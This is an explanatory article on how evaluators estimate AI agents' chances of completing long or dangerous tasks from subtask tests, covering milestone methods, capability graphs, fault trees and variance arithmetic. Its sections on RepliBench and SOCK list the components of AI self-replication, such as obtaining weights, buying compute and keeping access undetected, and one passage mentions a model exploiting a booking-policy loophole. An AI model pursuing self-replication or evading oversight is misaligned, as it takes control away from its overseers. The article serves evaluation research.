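# Estimating AI Capability from Measurements of Subtasks

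## What is being estimated, and why evaluators take tasks apart

Evaluators use measurements of subtasks to estimate how likely an AI system is to finish a long or difficult task when it seldom or never succeeds in direct tests of the whole task. They test the system on smaller pieces of the task, or record how far it gets, and use the results to calculate its chance of finishing. The methods borrow from reliability engineering, where engineers estimate the odds of failures too rare to wait for, and from psychological testing, where testers infer an ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because even occasional success at a task such as a cyberattack would matter.

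### An agent, a run and a success rate

Suppose a traveller asks an AI system to book a Friday flight to Lisbon for under 200 euros. The system has to search, pick a flight that fits, enter the passenger's details, pay, and check that a confirmation has arrived. A language model by itself only produces text. Other software has to give it the request, then repeatedly carry out the clicks and commands it writes, return the resulting page, and prompt it for the next move. Evaluators call this software a scaffold (or harness), and the model and scaffold together an agent. A test result measures the agent as a whole, because the same model may book more or fewer flights with a different scaffold.

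A run, also called a trial or rollout, is one attempt at the task, from the instructions to the final result. Someone then has to decide whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses a flight-booking example, in which the agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Judging the outcome can still be difficult. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result.

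Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task in one run and fail in the next. Its success rate is the probability that it completes a given task in one run under stated conditions, such as the tools it has and how much text it may produce before the evaluator stops it. The rate also depends on the task. The same agent might book a direct flight in 90% of runs and a trip with two connections in 50%.

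### Counting whole runs

The simplest way to measure a success rate is to run the whole task N times and divide the number of successes by N. This end-to-end estimate requires no theory of how the agent does the task. If an agent books the flight in 60 of 100 runs, there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

Rare successes take many runs to measure. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that an evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success, where p is the success rate. For an agent with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that average is 10,000 runs, but an evaluator who does exactly that many has a 37% chance of seeing no success. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about a million to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the success rate.

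Nobody tests long tasks on that scale. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. That is under $2 a run, so 10,000 runs of one average task would cost about $18,000. Harder tasks cost far more. In PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, one attempt with OpenAI's older o1 model cost about $400 and took 12 hours on a graphics processor. Ten thousand attempts at a single paper would cost about $4 million. A review of ability metrics by METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, includes the general form of this calculation, in which the expected cost of one success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

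Evaluators do 10 or 100 runs and often see no successes. At the usual 95% confidence, even 100 failures in a row still allow a true success rate near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p) to the power 100, which drops to 5% only when p reaches 2.95%. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs.) An agent with a 2.95% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 more attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, likewise argue that when a test for dangerous capabilities records only failures, it gives evidence about single attempts, whereas the risk after release concerns a whole campaign of attempts.

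A row of zeros may also result from a broken task. According to Anthropic, this is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails all of many runs. For example, the instructions may leave out a detail that the grader checks.

Small success rates are also worth estimating because they can grow quickly. Højmark and colleagues observe that one mistake can make a long run fail, so a slight drop in an agent's error rate can greatly increase its success rate on the whole task. For example, if a task has 50 steps and mistakes can't be corrected, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish in about 8% of runs. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 60%.

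### Bias and variance

Any estimate is subject to bias, which is its average error in one direction, and variance, which is how much it scatters from sample to sample. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts to book a flight, and an evaluator gives it 20 runs. The expected number of successes is two, but about 12% of such tests will produce none, and about 13% will produce four or more, giving an estimated success rate of at least 20%. Over many repeats the estimates average 10%, so they are unbiased but vary a good deal. The variance of the end-to-end estimate is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true success rate and N is the number of runs, so it shrinks as runs are added.

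If each test instead has 2,000 runs but the grader misses half of the successful bookings, nearly every test will give an estimate between 4% and 6%. These estimates vary little, but they center on half the true rate, and more runs would only bring them closer to that wrong number.

When success is rare, an unbiased estimate can be close to useless. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator does 100 runs, about 90% of tests will give an estimate of zero and about 9% will give 1%, which is ten times too high. The average over many tests equals the true rate, but no single test can come close to it, because 100 runs cannot yield a figure between zero and 1%. A method that always gave an estimate between 0.05% and 0.08% would be biased, but most people would still prefer it. Evaluators who work from subtasks accept some risk of bias in exchange for much less scatter, and whether this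 is worthwhile depends on how large the bias is.

### Three questions that one score can hide

Someone who asks how good an agent is at booking travel may want to know the chance that it books a particular flight, its ability across bookings of that kind, or how it will do on a booking that nobody has tested. The same table of results supports a different answer to each question, with a different margin of error.

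*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example of a population with two tasks. One comes up 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds on it at a rate of 0.2. The other comes up 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds on it at a rate of 0.8. The average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is correct for the population as a whole but not for either task. The average would also change if the mix of tasks changed, even if the agent stayed the same.

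More runs per task reduce only part of the uncertainty in a mean score. For a mean over M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance into a part from chance within each task, which falls as N grows, and a part from differences between tasks, which does not. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 tasks from a large population with the same 75/25 mix of success rates. With one run per task, the standard error of the mean is about 11 percentage points. With 100 runs per task it is about 6, and only adding new tasks will lower it noticeably further. The formula also does not account for the possibility that the 20 tasks are a poor sample of what people really ask for.

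*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes a similar distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators commonly report one percentage without deciding which of these they mean. The choice can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

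An average still depends on which tasks went into it, which is why many researchers want a measure of ability that does not. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows the psychological tradition and defines a capability as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks. It is latent because nobody observes it directly, and monotonic because more of it never lowers the chance of success. On this view, a result depends on the agent's level of ability and the demands of the task, so someone who knew both could predict how the agent would do on a task outside the test.

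The main difficulty is knowing the demands of a new task. NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Human working time is another possible measure, but its usefulness for prediction depends heavily on whether an agent's time horizon (the human completion time of tasks that the agent completes at a set rate, usually half the time) is stable across tasks. If it were, METR notes, evaluators could predict the agent's performance on a new task without testing it there first.

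### From parts to the whole

Suppose the agent that succeeds once in 10,000 runs must pass four stages in order, with a 10% chance of passing each. If an evaluator can start the agent at the beginning of any stage, 100 tries per stage are enough to expect ten successes at each, and multiplying the four success rates gives the original 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can therefore run 400 short tests instead of an impractical number of long ones. The short tests also show which stage holds the agent up, which failed full runs graded only at the end would not.

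Evaluators have several ways to get from parts to a whole:

- Chains of stages treat the task as a sequence and multiply the chances of passing each stage. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies similar reasoning to task length, with longer tasks as larger sets of subtasks where failing any one fails the task.
- Graphs of component skills break a capability into the abilities it seems to require, test each with tasks of its own, and combine the results according to which abilities depend on which.
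- Counts of completed steps record how far each run got, so that a run that stops at the payment page scores higher than one that never finds a flight.
- Statistical models over many tasks infer an agent's ability and each task's difficulty from the whole pattern of successes and failures.

Chains are suited to estimating whether a particular agent will complete a particular task. Skill graphs and statistical models are meant more for estimating ability across a kind of task and on tasks nobody has tried. Step counts are the easiest to collect, but turning them into a probability of finishing takes further evidence, because completing eight steps out of ten does not mean an agent has an 80% chance of finishing.

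### The call for a science of evaluations

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called for a "science of evaluations", meaning research on the tests themselves, in its post *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (22 January 2024). Companies and lawmakers were beginning to tie decisions to test results, which Apollo Research thought were too fragile to support those decisions. The post cited a study which found that subtle changes in prompt formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

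*We need a Science of Evals* centres the proposed field on whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the results. It compares the field to aviation, which went from getting planes to fly at all to setting statistical safety standards. In Apollo Research's view, evaluators in a mature field should be able to say whether a test supports a guarantee such as "less likely than 1 in 10000 under normal use conditions", and how well results on current systems predict results on future ones. Supporting that guarantee at 95% confidence by counting whole runs alone would take about 30,000 runs without a bad outcome. The term has since reached government. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, described the science of evaluation as "a fast-moving field" in its summary of a 2025 meeting of national institutes.

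In the comments under *We need a Science of Evals*, one reader objected that it grouped different kinds of experiments together. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something, while propensity tests measure whether it will do it in practice. The commenter doubted that such a broad field could become a science without a narrower target. Apollo Research agreed that the field needed subcategories but defended the wide scope, arguing that evaluators need a reason to trust their results whichever kind of test they run.

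Both points seem right, and the commenter's matters more for anyone working with subtasks. In a capability test, the evaluator may coach the agent, give it better tools or start it at the payment page, and one clean success shows that it can pay. In a test of behaviour, the same help changes what is being measured. For example, if the evaluator wants to know whether the booking agent would use a stored credit card without asking, starting the run with the card details on the screen creates a different situation from the one the traveller will face. A single score also mixes capability with behaviour, since an agent that declines to pay and an agent that cannot work the payment form both score zero at that stage. The methods for combining subtask results mostly assume a capability test in which the agent is trying.

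Another commenter wanted less focus on standards and more on prediction, and thought evaluators could make surprising progress by gradually collecting cases where they "can predict something from something else". Apollo Research replied that better predictions were the goal.

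## Breaking a capability into components and combining the results

Some capabilities, such as booking travel, cover more tasks than anyone can test, and others, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet, would be unsafe to test in full. For both kinds, evaluators can instead break the capability into a graph of component skills, test those, and combine the results. The arithmetic for combining them is simple, but it is harder to know whether the list of components is complete and whether an agent that fails at one tends to fail at the others.

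### Drawing a capability graph

The evaluator starts by stating the capability precisely. "Can book travel" leaves open who picks the itinerary and who pays. A better version is "given a request and a payment card, books a trip that meets the request, without further help". For that statement to be true, an agent must be able to find suitable trips, enter the traveller's details and pay. The evaluator then breaks each of these abilities into the abilities it requires, until they are small enough to test directly.

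The result is a directed acyclic graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines between them. It is directed if every line is an arrow, and here each arrow runs from a component to whatever requires it. It is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If paying depended on searching and searching on paying, the calculation could not start with either. Several components can also require the same one, which a simple tree would not show. For example, an agent fills in web forms both to enter the traveller's details and to pay, so form-filling is a single node with two arrows leaving it.

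The evaluator then writes tasks for the nodes at the bottom, usually several for each, because an agent may complete one airline's form and fail on another's. The evaluator grades the runs to get a success rate for each node, then combines the rates upwards to estimate the capability at the top.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes this procedure for capabilities that could lead to people losing control of AI. The institute's researchers use a directed acyclic graph to break each capability into sub-capabilities, then build tests for each of these, often with simulated websites and networks. They run the tests on leading models before and after release, and the separate scores show them in more detail how a worrying capability develops.

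### RepliBench

The institute applied the method to self-replication. An early version of its benchmark had 50 tasks, and the version it published in 2025, called RepliBench, had 86 tasks in 20 families. The main components are obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. Abilities lower in the graph include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

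According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on a subset of 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. (These scores are history, and do not describe the models of late 2026.)

A score of 60% did not mean that a model would replicate itself in 60% of attempts. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. Suppose an agent's success rates on four required components are 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%. The average is 60%, but if the components are independent, the agent will complete all four in about 6% of attempts. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete the actions in sequence, undetected.

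*SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, grades models by the highest level of replication they reach in a controlled command-line environment. Eight models completed 26 of 40 model–task pairs, and none got past level 2 on either of the benchmark's two scales. A level comes closer to describing the whole capability than an average over components does, but it gives less detail about which component holds a model back.

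An agent can also pass tests of each part of a task but fail to put the parts together. The UK AI Security Institute found this when it tested models on designing plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find and retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases, but they struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Joining the pieces is also a component, so a graph without a node for it would overestimate the capability.

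### All of the inputs, or any one of them

A booking needs both a suitable flight and a payment, so booking is an AND node, which succeeds only if all its inputs do. The agent may be able to pay by card or by bank transfer, so payment is an OR node, where any one input is enough. If the inputs are independent, the success rate of an AND node is the product of their success rates, and the success rate of an OR node with inputs A and B is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The last term is subtracted because P(A) + P(B) double-counts the cases in which both would work. An agent that succeeds with cards 60% of the time and with transfers 50% of the time can therefore pay in 80% of runs.

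This assumes that the agent can try another method after one fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE node for cases where any input would be enough but the agent has time or opportunity to try only one. If a failed payment cancels the booking, an agent that picks a method at random will succeed 55% of the time instead of 80%.

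Nuclear and aviation engineers draw much the same diagram for failures. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted "top event", such as a reactor losing its cooling, and trace its causes through AND and OR gates. To turn a capability graph into a fault tree, replace every success with a failure and swap the ANDs and ORs. For example, the booking fails if the agent finds no suitable flight, or if the card and the transfer both fail. The UK AI Security Institute uses an adapted version of fault tree analysis to map how people could lose control of an AI system.

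In a fault tree, a cut set is a group of failures that together guarantee the top event. Failing to find a flight is a cut set by itself, whereas failing to pay by card is not, because the agent can still pay by transfer. A common-cause failure disables several components at once. For example, a second way to pay helps little if an agent that cannot use the card form cannot use the transfer form either.

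For the same reason, a component shared by two branches can be counted twice. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being able to use a given website's forms. To enter the traveller's details, it must also read a passport scan correctly, and to pay, it must also pass the bank's security check. It succeeds at each of these 90% of the time. Each branch then has a 72% success rate, and multiplying the two gives 52%, but this counts the forms twice. If an agent that can use one of the forms can always use the other, the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%.

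### How much dependence can matter

When evaluators test components separately, they often don't know how the components depend on one another. Suppose a capability requires three components, with success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If success on each is independent of the others, the probability that the agent succeeds at all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378.

In 100 attempts at the whole task, the first component would fail in 10, the second in 30 and the third in 40. If no two components fail in the same attempt, 80 attempts fail and 20 succeed. If the failures overlap as much as possible, so that the first two components fail only in attempts where the third also fails, 40 attempts fail and 60 succeed. The same three test scores are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0.2 to 0.6.

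In general, the success rate of an AND node can be no higher than that of its weakest input. It can be no lower than the sum of the input rates minus (n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, or zero if that is negative. These limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, widen quickly as inputs are added. With ten components at 90% each, the estimate assuming independence is 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 90%. To guarantee 90% for the whole from separate tests alone, an agent would need about 99% on each component.

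The component success rates also set lower and upper limits on the success rate of an OR node. The agent that can pay by card in 60% of runs and by transfer in 50% could succeed in as few as 60% of runs, if transfers work only when cards do, or in every run, if at least one method always works.

Failures at different steps probably overlap more often than they would by chance, because a confusing website or a vague request makes several steps harder at once. This would put the true success rate of an AND node above the product of the steps' success rates. The true rate can also fall below the product. For example, an agent that can process only a limited amount of text may use so much of that limit to search well that it has too little left for the payment step.

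Evaluators can narrow the range by testing some components together. If a joint test of the first two components in the example gave a success rate of 0.7, that would mean the model always succeeds at the first when it succeeds at the second. The range for all three would shrink from 0.2–0.6 to 0.3–0.6. A joint test of the last two would usually be more informative, since they account for most of the failures.

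### Claims that one failure rules out the whole

The upper limit holds however the components depend on each other, so a very low score on one required component is among the most useful results a graph can give. If an agent can't keep access to a computer, it can't maintain copies of itself there, however good it is at obtaining money. Such arguments treat the failed component as a bottleneck. The UK AI Security Institute aims to identify which cyber capabilities are most likely to be bottlenecks, and what would happen if models acquired them.

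The logic of a bottleneck claim is valid, but its premises, including the measured score, are often weak. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model, and if all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be up to 26% at 95% confidence. A bottleneck claim needs many more runs, along with some assurance that the task works and that the model performed at its full ability.

Missing an alternative causes a more serious error. Suppose the three required components have success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05. The success rate for the whole task is then at most 5%, or about 3% if the components are independent. If the evaluator missed another way to achieve the third component, and it works half the time, the maximum rises to 55% and the estimate assuming independence rises to 33%. People draw these graphs largely by thinking about how a person would do the task, and an agent may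 do it differently. For example, the model that found a loophole in an airline's booking policy used a method its evaluators had not anticipated.

Leaving out a node for an alternative makes the estimate too low, whereas leaving out one for a requirement, such as joining the DNA sequences in the right order, makes it too high. So an evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe should worry mainly about missing alternatives.

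Human help has the same effect as an alternative route. If a person reliably does the third component, the agent needs only the other two, and the estimate that assumes independence rises from 3% to 63%. The bottleneck may still hold for a model escaping on its own, but it may disappear for criminals using a model if one of them has the missing skill. The UK AI Security Institute therefore has cyber and AI specialists work with models, partly to find the minimum human input an agent needs to complete a task. This minimum is more informative than a score of zero, because a bottleneck that an expert can remove in ten minutes offers far less protection than one that takes a month.

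### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Some researchers extend the graph to estimate how much harm would result from what an agent can do. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

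One scenario is ransomware against small companies. An attacker without AI must get through nine uncertain steps, with estimated success rates between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6.4%. Ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year would therefore succeed 128 times, causing $102 million in damage at about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying is valid only if each step's estimate assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps, as the researchers intended. If the nine rates came from separate tests, the overall success rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%, and the annual damage could be as high as $800 million.

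The model uses benchmark scores to represent AI capability. Nobody has measured how often criminals succeed at each step with a given AI system, so the researchers collected estimates. They described a benchmark task, asked people to assume it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and asked how likely an attacker with that system would be to pass a given step. The tasks came from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws. Nine experts gave estimates for the small-company scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts.

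In the small-company scenario, the language model's most likely value for the first uncertain step was 60% without AI, 66% with the best AI of October 2025, and 77% with an AI that could solve the whole benchmark. Expected damage was higher with the October 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in two. The researchers attribute the two decreases partly to the language model's comments that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

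The weak point is converting a score to a probability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect the two, and an earlier SaferAI pilot showed how much the probability can depend on who estimates it. In that pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single step, creating and deploying malware, which they assumed would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of that time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

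The experts in the pilot worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same information. For the fourth of five tasks, final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. Members of the first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a capable model. Members of the second thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware work. The sample was tiny. Only seven experts finished, and the researchers discarded data from two who had misread the question. But the disagreement is reasonable, and more puzzles would not settle it. It also changes the total proportionally, because the estimates for each step are multiplied together. Raising one step from 25% to 33% increases expected damage by about a third, while raising it to 60% more than doubles it. If the groups disagreed this much on three steps,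 their totals would differ by a factor of about six.

The later study has other problems matching its benchmarks to what it estimates. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the researchers based the chance of extracting a ransom on Cybench results, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. They also had to express each system's results as the hardest task it could solve. The best system on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

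The estimates also depended on who made them. In the small-company scenario, where both experts and the language model gave estimates, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases less than a tenth of the experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and see more value in showing where experts disagree.

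Both studies recommend measuring the steps more directly, for example with trials that compare how often people succeed with and without AI. Such trials would replace some of the guesswork, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one in which a state's best hackers attack a defence company. They also cover only existing AI systems, whereas a mapping from benchmark scores is appealing because it gives estimates for systems nobody has built yet.

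## Multiplying the success rates of successive milestones

When a task's stages come in a fixed order, an evaluator can test the agent on each stage separately and multiply the success rates. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), for tasks that an agent had failed in every full run. The arithmetic is the same as for an AND node, but each rate is conditional on the earlier stages.

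### How the method works

In the version that Højmark and colleagues analysed, the evaluator chooses milestones that a run must pass in order, sets the agent up at the start of each stage, and runs it there a fixed number of times. The share of those runs that pass is an estimate of the conditional success rate, meaning the probability of passing the stage given that the agent has passed the earlier ones. The estimate for the task is the product of these rates:

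P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1, M2) × …

Here P(M2 | M1) is the probability of passing the second milestone given that the agent has passed the first.

Multiplying stage rates does not assume that the stages are independent. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for agents that find their way out of one building and into another, calculates stage rates within a single set of full runs. If 50 of 100 runs pass one stage, 20 of those 50 pass the next, and 4 of those 20 finish, the product is 50/100 × 20/50 × 4/20. The middle numbers cancel and leave 4/100, which is the same as the end-to-end estimate and therefore no more precise. Only 20 runs test the last stage, and on a hard enough task none would reach it.

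The milestone method runs a full set of tests on every stage, so the evaluator has to prepare the starting points. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the correct rate for the whole task only if every successful run passes the milestones in order and the agent does as well from the prepared starting points as from the ones it would reach by itself.

Researchers commonly prepare a starting point in one of two ways. Phuong and colleagues filled in the earlier stages with a golden solution, a correct solution written by a human, which works even if the agent never passes those stages. Højmark and colleagues instead saved the agent's own successful runs at each milestone and picked one at random for each test of the next stage. They saved the text of the run and the number of messages the agent had left, so an agent that wasted messages early had fewer for later stages, as in a full run.

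### The Bayesian version

If an agent fails every test at one stage, multiplying the stages' pass rates gives an estimate of zero for the whole task, however few tests there were. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution over each stage's success rate and updates it with the test results. They used a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate as equally likely. After s passes and f failures it becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which has a mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so an agent that fails all ten tests at a stage gets a mean estimate of 1/12. *DrSai* (2026), a report on agents that analyse particle-physics data, uses the same Beta(1, 1) starting point for its subtask success rates.

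To combine the stages, the evaluator can draw one rate at random from each stage's distribution, multiply the draws, and repeat this many times. The resulting products show how uncertain the estimate for the whole task is. Phuong and colleagues ran each agent ten times per milestone and reported an upper limit that the task's success rate had a 97.5% probability of falling below. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all 40 tests. The reported upper limit was below 1 in 2,700.

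By the same calculation, forty failures on the whole task would have given an upper limit of 8.6%, over 200 times higher. The difference comes entirely from assuming that an agent must pass all four milestones and that their success rates multiply.

Assuming a flat distribution for the success rate at each milestone is also pessimistic about the whole task. Before any tests, the average success rate is 1/2 per milestone, so the average estimate for the whole task is 6% with four milestones and 0.1% with ten. An agent that passed all ten tests at each of ten milestones would get an average estimate of only 42%. With 100 tests per milestone, it would get 91%. Evaluators who use many milestones therefore need more tests at each one, or a different starting distribution.

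The upper limit also applies to only one pass through the task. To allow for retries, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the 40 failures and calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make while its chance of finishing the task stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent could make 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, because it then needs four successes in a row to finish, but only ten if it keeps every milestone it has passed. Many real tasks are closer to the second case because, for example, a downloaded file usually stays downloaded.

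### Why the estimate scatters less

If an agent passes each stage of a two-stage booking task, search and payment, in 1 of 20 attempts, its true success rate is 1 in 400. In 100 full runs, about five reach the payment stage, so the evaluator learns very little about payment. The variance of the end-to-end estimate is p(1 − p)/N = (1/400)(399/400)/100, or about 0.0000249. The standard error, its square root, is about 0.50 percentage points, twice the true success rate.

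Now suppose that the evaluator tests each stage 100 times. Each stage's estimate has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475, so the average of its square is 0.05² + 0.000475 = 0.002975. If X and Y are independent estimates for the two stages, the variance of their product is the average of X² times the average of Y², minus the square of the true rate:

0.002975² − 0.0025² ≈ 0.0000026

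This variance is about 9.6 times lower than the end-to-end variance. A simulation by Højmark and colleagues with ten million repeats gave a factor of 9.5. The standard error falls to 0.16 points. The chance of an estimate of exactly zero falls from 78% to about 1%, which may matter more in practice.

The comparison assumes that 100 full runs cost as much as 100 tests of each half, which is roughly true if failed runs continue to the end. If the evaluator stops each run when the search fails, 100 full runs take only about 105 stage attempts instead of 200. The milestone method then has about a fivefold advantage at equal cost.

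Højmark and colleagues also prove that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the end-to-end estimate with the same number of tests, if the milestones are necessary stages. Their proof uses a shortened formula for the variance of a product, which would give an advantage of 10.5 in the example, but the result also holds with the full formula.

Further milestones help less. A stage with success rate p adds about (1/p − 1)/N to the squared relative error of the estimate. For the undivided task, 1/p − 1 is 399. Splitting it into two stages, each with a success rate of 1/20, reduces this to 19 + 19 = 38. Four equal stages, each with a success rate of 22%, reduce the total to 14, and eight reduce it to 9. The total can't fall below the natural logarithm of 400, which is about 6, however many stages there are. The exact variance is 10 times lower than the end-to-end variance with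 two stages, 27 times lower with four, 43 times lower with eight and 53 times lower with sixteen. The reduction never gets much beyond 65 times.

The placement of the milestones also matters. If the agent finds a flight half the time and then pays in 1 of 200 attempts, the total is 1 + 199 = 200, so splitting the task only halves the variance. An evaluator reduces the variance most by dividing the hardest part.

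### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct comparison. Most came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and involved running commands, writing Python code and solving logic or arithmetic problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the previous one, which should favour the method. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four.

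The researchers ran each full task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. An agent could send up to 30 messages in a run. The instructions were the same in both conditions and told the agent to submit its intermediate answers at certain points, so that software could check them.

The researchers then graded the full runs in two ways. With the milestones enforced, a run succeeded only if every intermediate answer and the final one were correct and in order. With outcome grading, only the final answer counted. All figures in the table except the number of milestones are percentages.

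| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full runs, milestones enforced | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 (0.3) | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 (45.2) | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 (23.2) | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 (75.3) | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 (39.8) | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 (47.7) | 46 | 79 |
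| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 (84.4) | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 (32.8) | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 (64.9) | 58 | 91 |
| Double, then double | 8 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 | 96 |

With the milestones enforced, nine of the method's ten intervals contained the measured rate, and its estimates were too low by an average of less than two percentage points.

When only the final answer was graded, all ten estimates were too low, by 14 percentage points on average, and seven intervals missed the measured rate. Some errors were large. In the scavenger hunt, where the agent follows puzzles through a series of folders, the estimate was 39%, but the agent found the right answer in 79% of runs. For the freon problem, the estimate was 56% and the measured rate was 91%.

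Two of the seven misses, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, could easily be due to chance. Their measured rates were within two points of the upper limits, and a rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. Chance can't explain the misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon problem. In each, 33 of the 100 runs produced the right final answer without a correct submission at every milestone.

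The experiment has a limited range. Both models are old, and nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, while the method is meant for rare successes. (The researchers also tried estimates based on how much help an expert had to give, and these were much worse on most of the tasks.)

### How runs get around milestones

The estimates are low partly because an agent can do the stages in another order. In a DeepMind task called "Build product", the agent was supposed to sign up for a recipe data service before installing Flask, a toolkit for building websites, but it could install Flask first. Likewise, a programmer can fix the bugs in a large codebase in many orders. An evaluator can merge such stages into one milestone, but then the method reduces variance less.

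Agents can also skip a stage. In one of the ten tasks, a subtask had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous milestone could still guess correctly one time in 12. The milestone estimate leaves out successes that follow such a guess. The resulting bias can be worst when success is rare, which is when evaluators most need the method. If an agent passes the earlier milestone 10% of the time and then finishes half the time, the estimate is 5%. If it can also guess its way past the milestone one time in 12 when it fails, its true success rate is 8.75%. If it passes the earlier milestone only 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.5% and the true rate is about 4.6%, or roughly nine times as high.

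The agent may also take a route that the evaluators didn't plan for. In the marathon problem, they expected it to work in kilometres per hour, and the agent used marathons per hour. This is a valid way to reach the answer, but it doesn't produce the expected intermediate number. More open-ended tasks have more such routes.

Sometimes the agent reaches the milestone but the grader can't tell. The agent may use the wrong format, forget to submit, or do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Checking the outcome directly, instead of relying on the agent to report it, would help.

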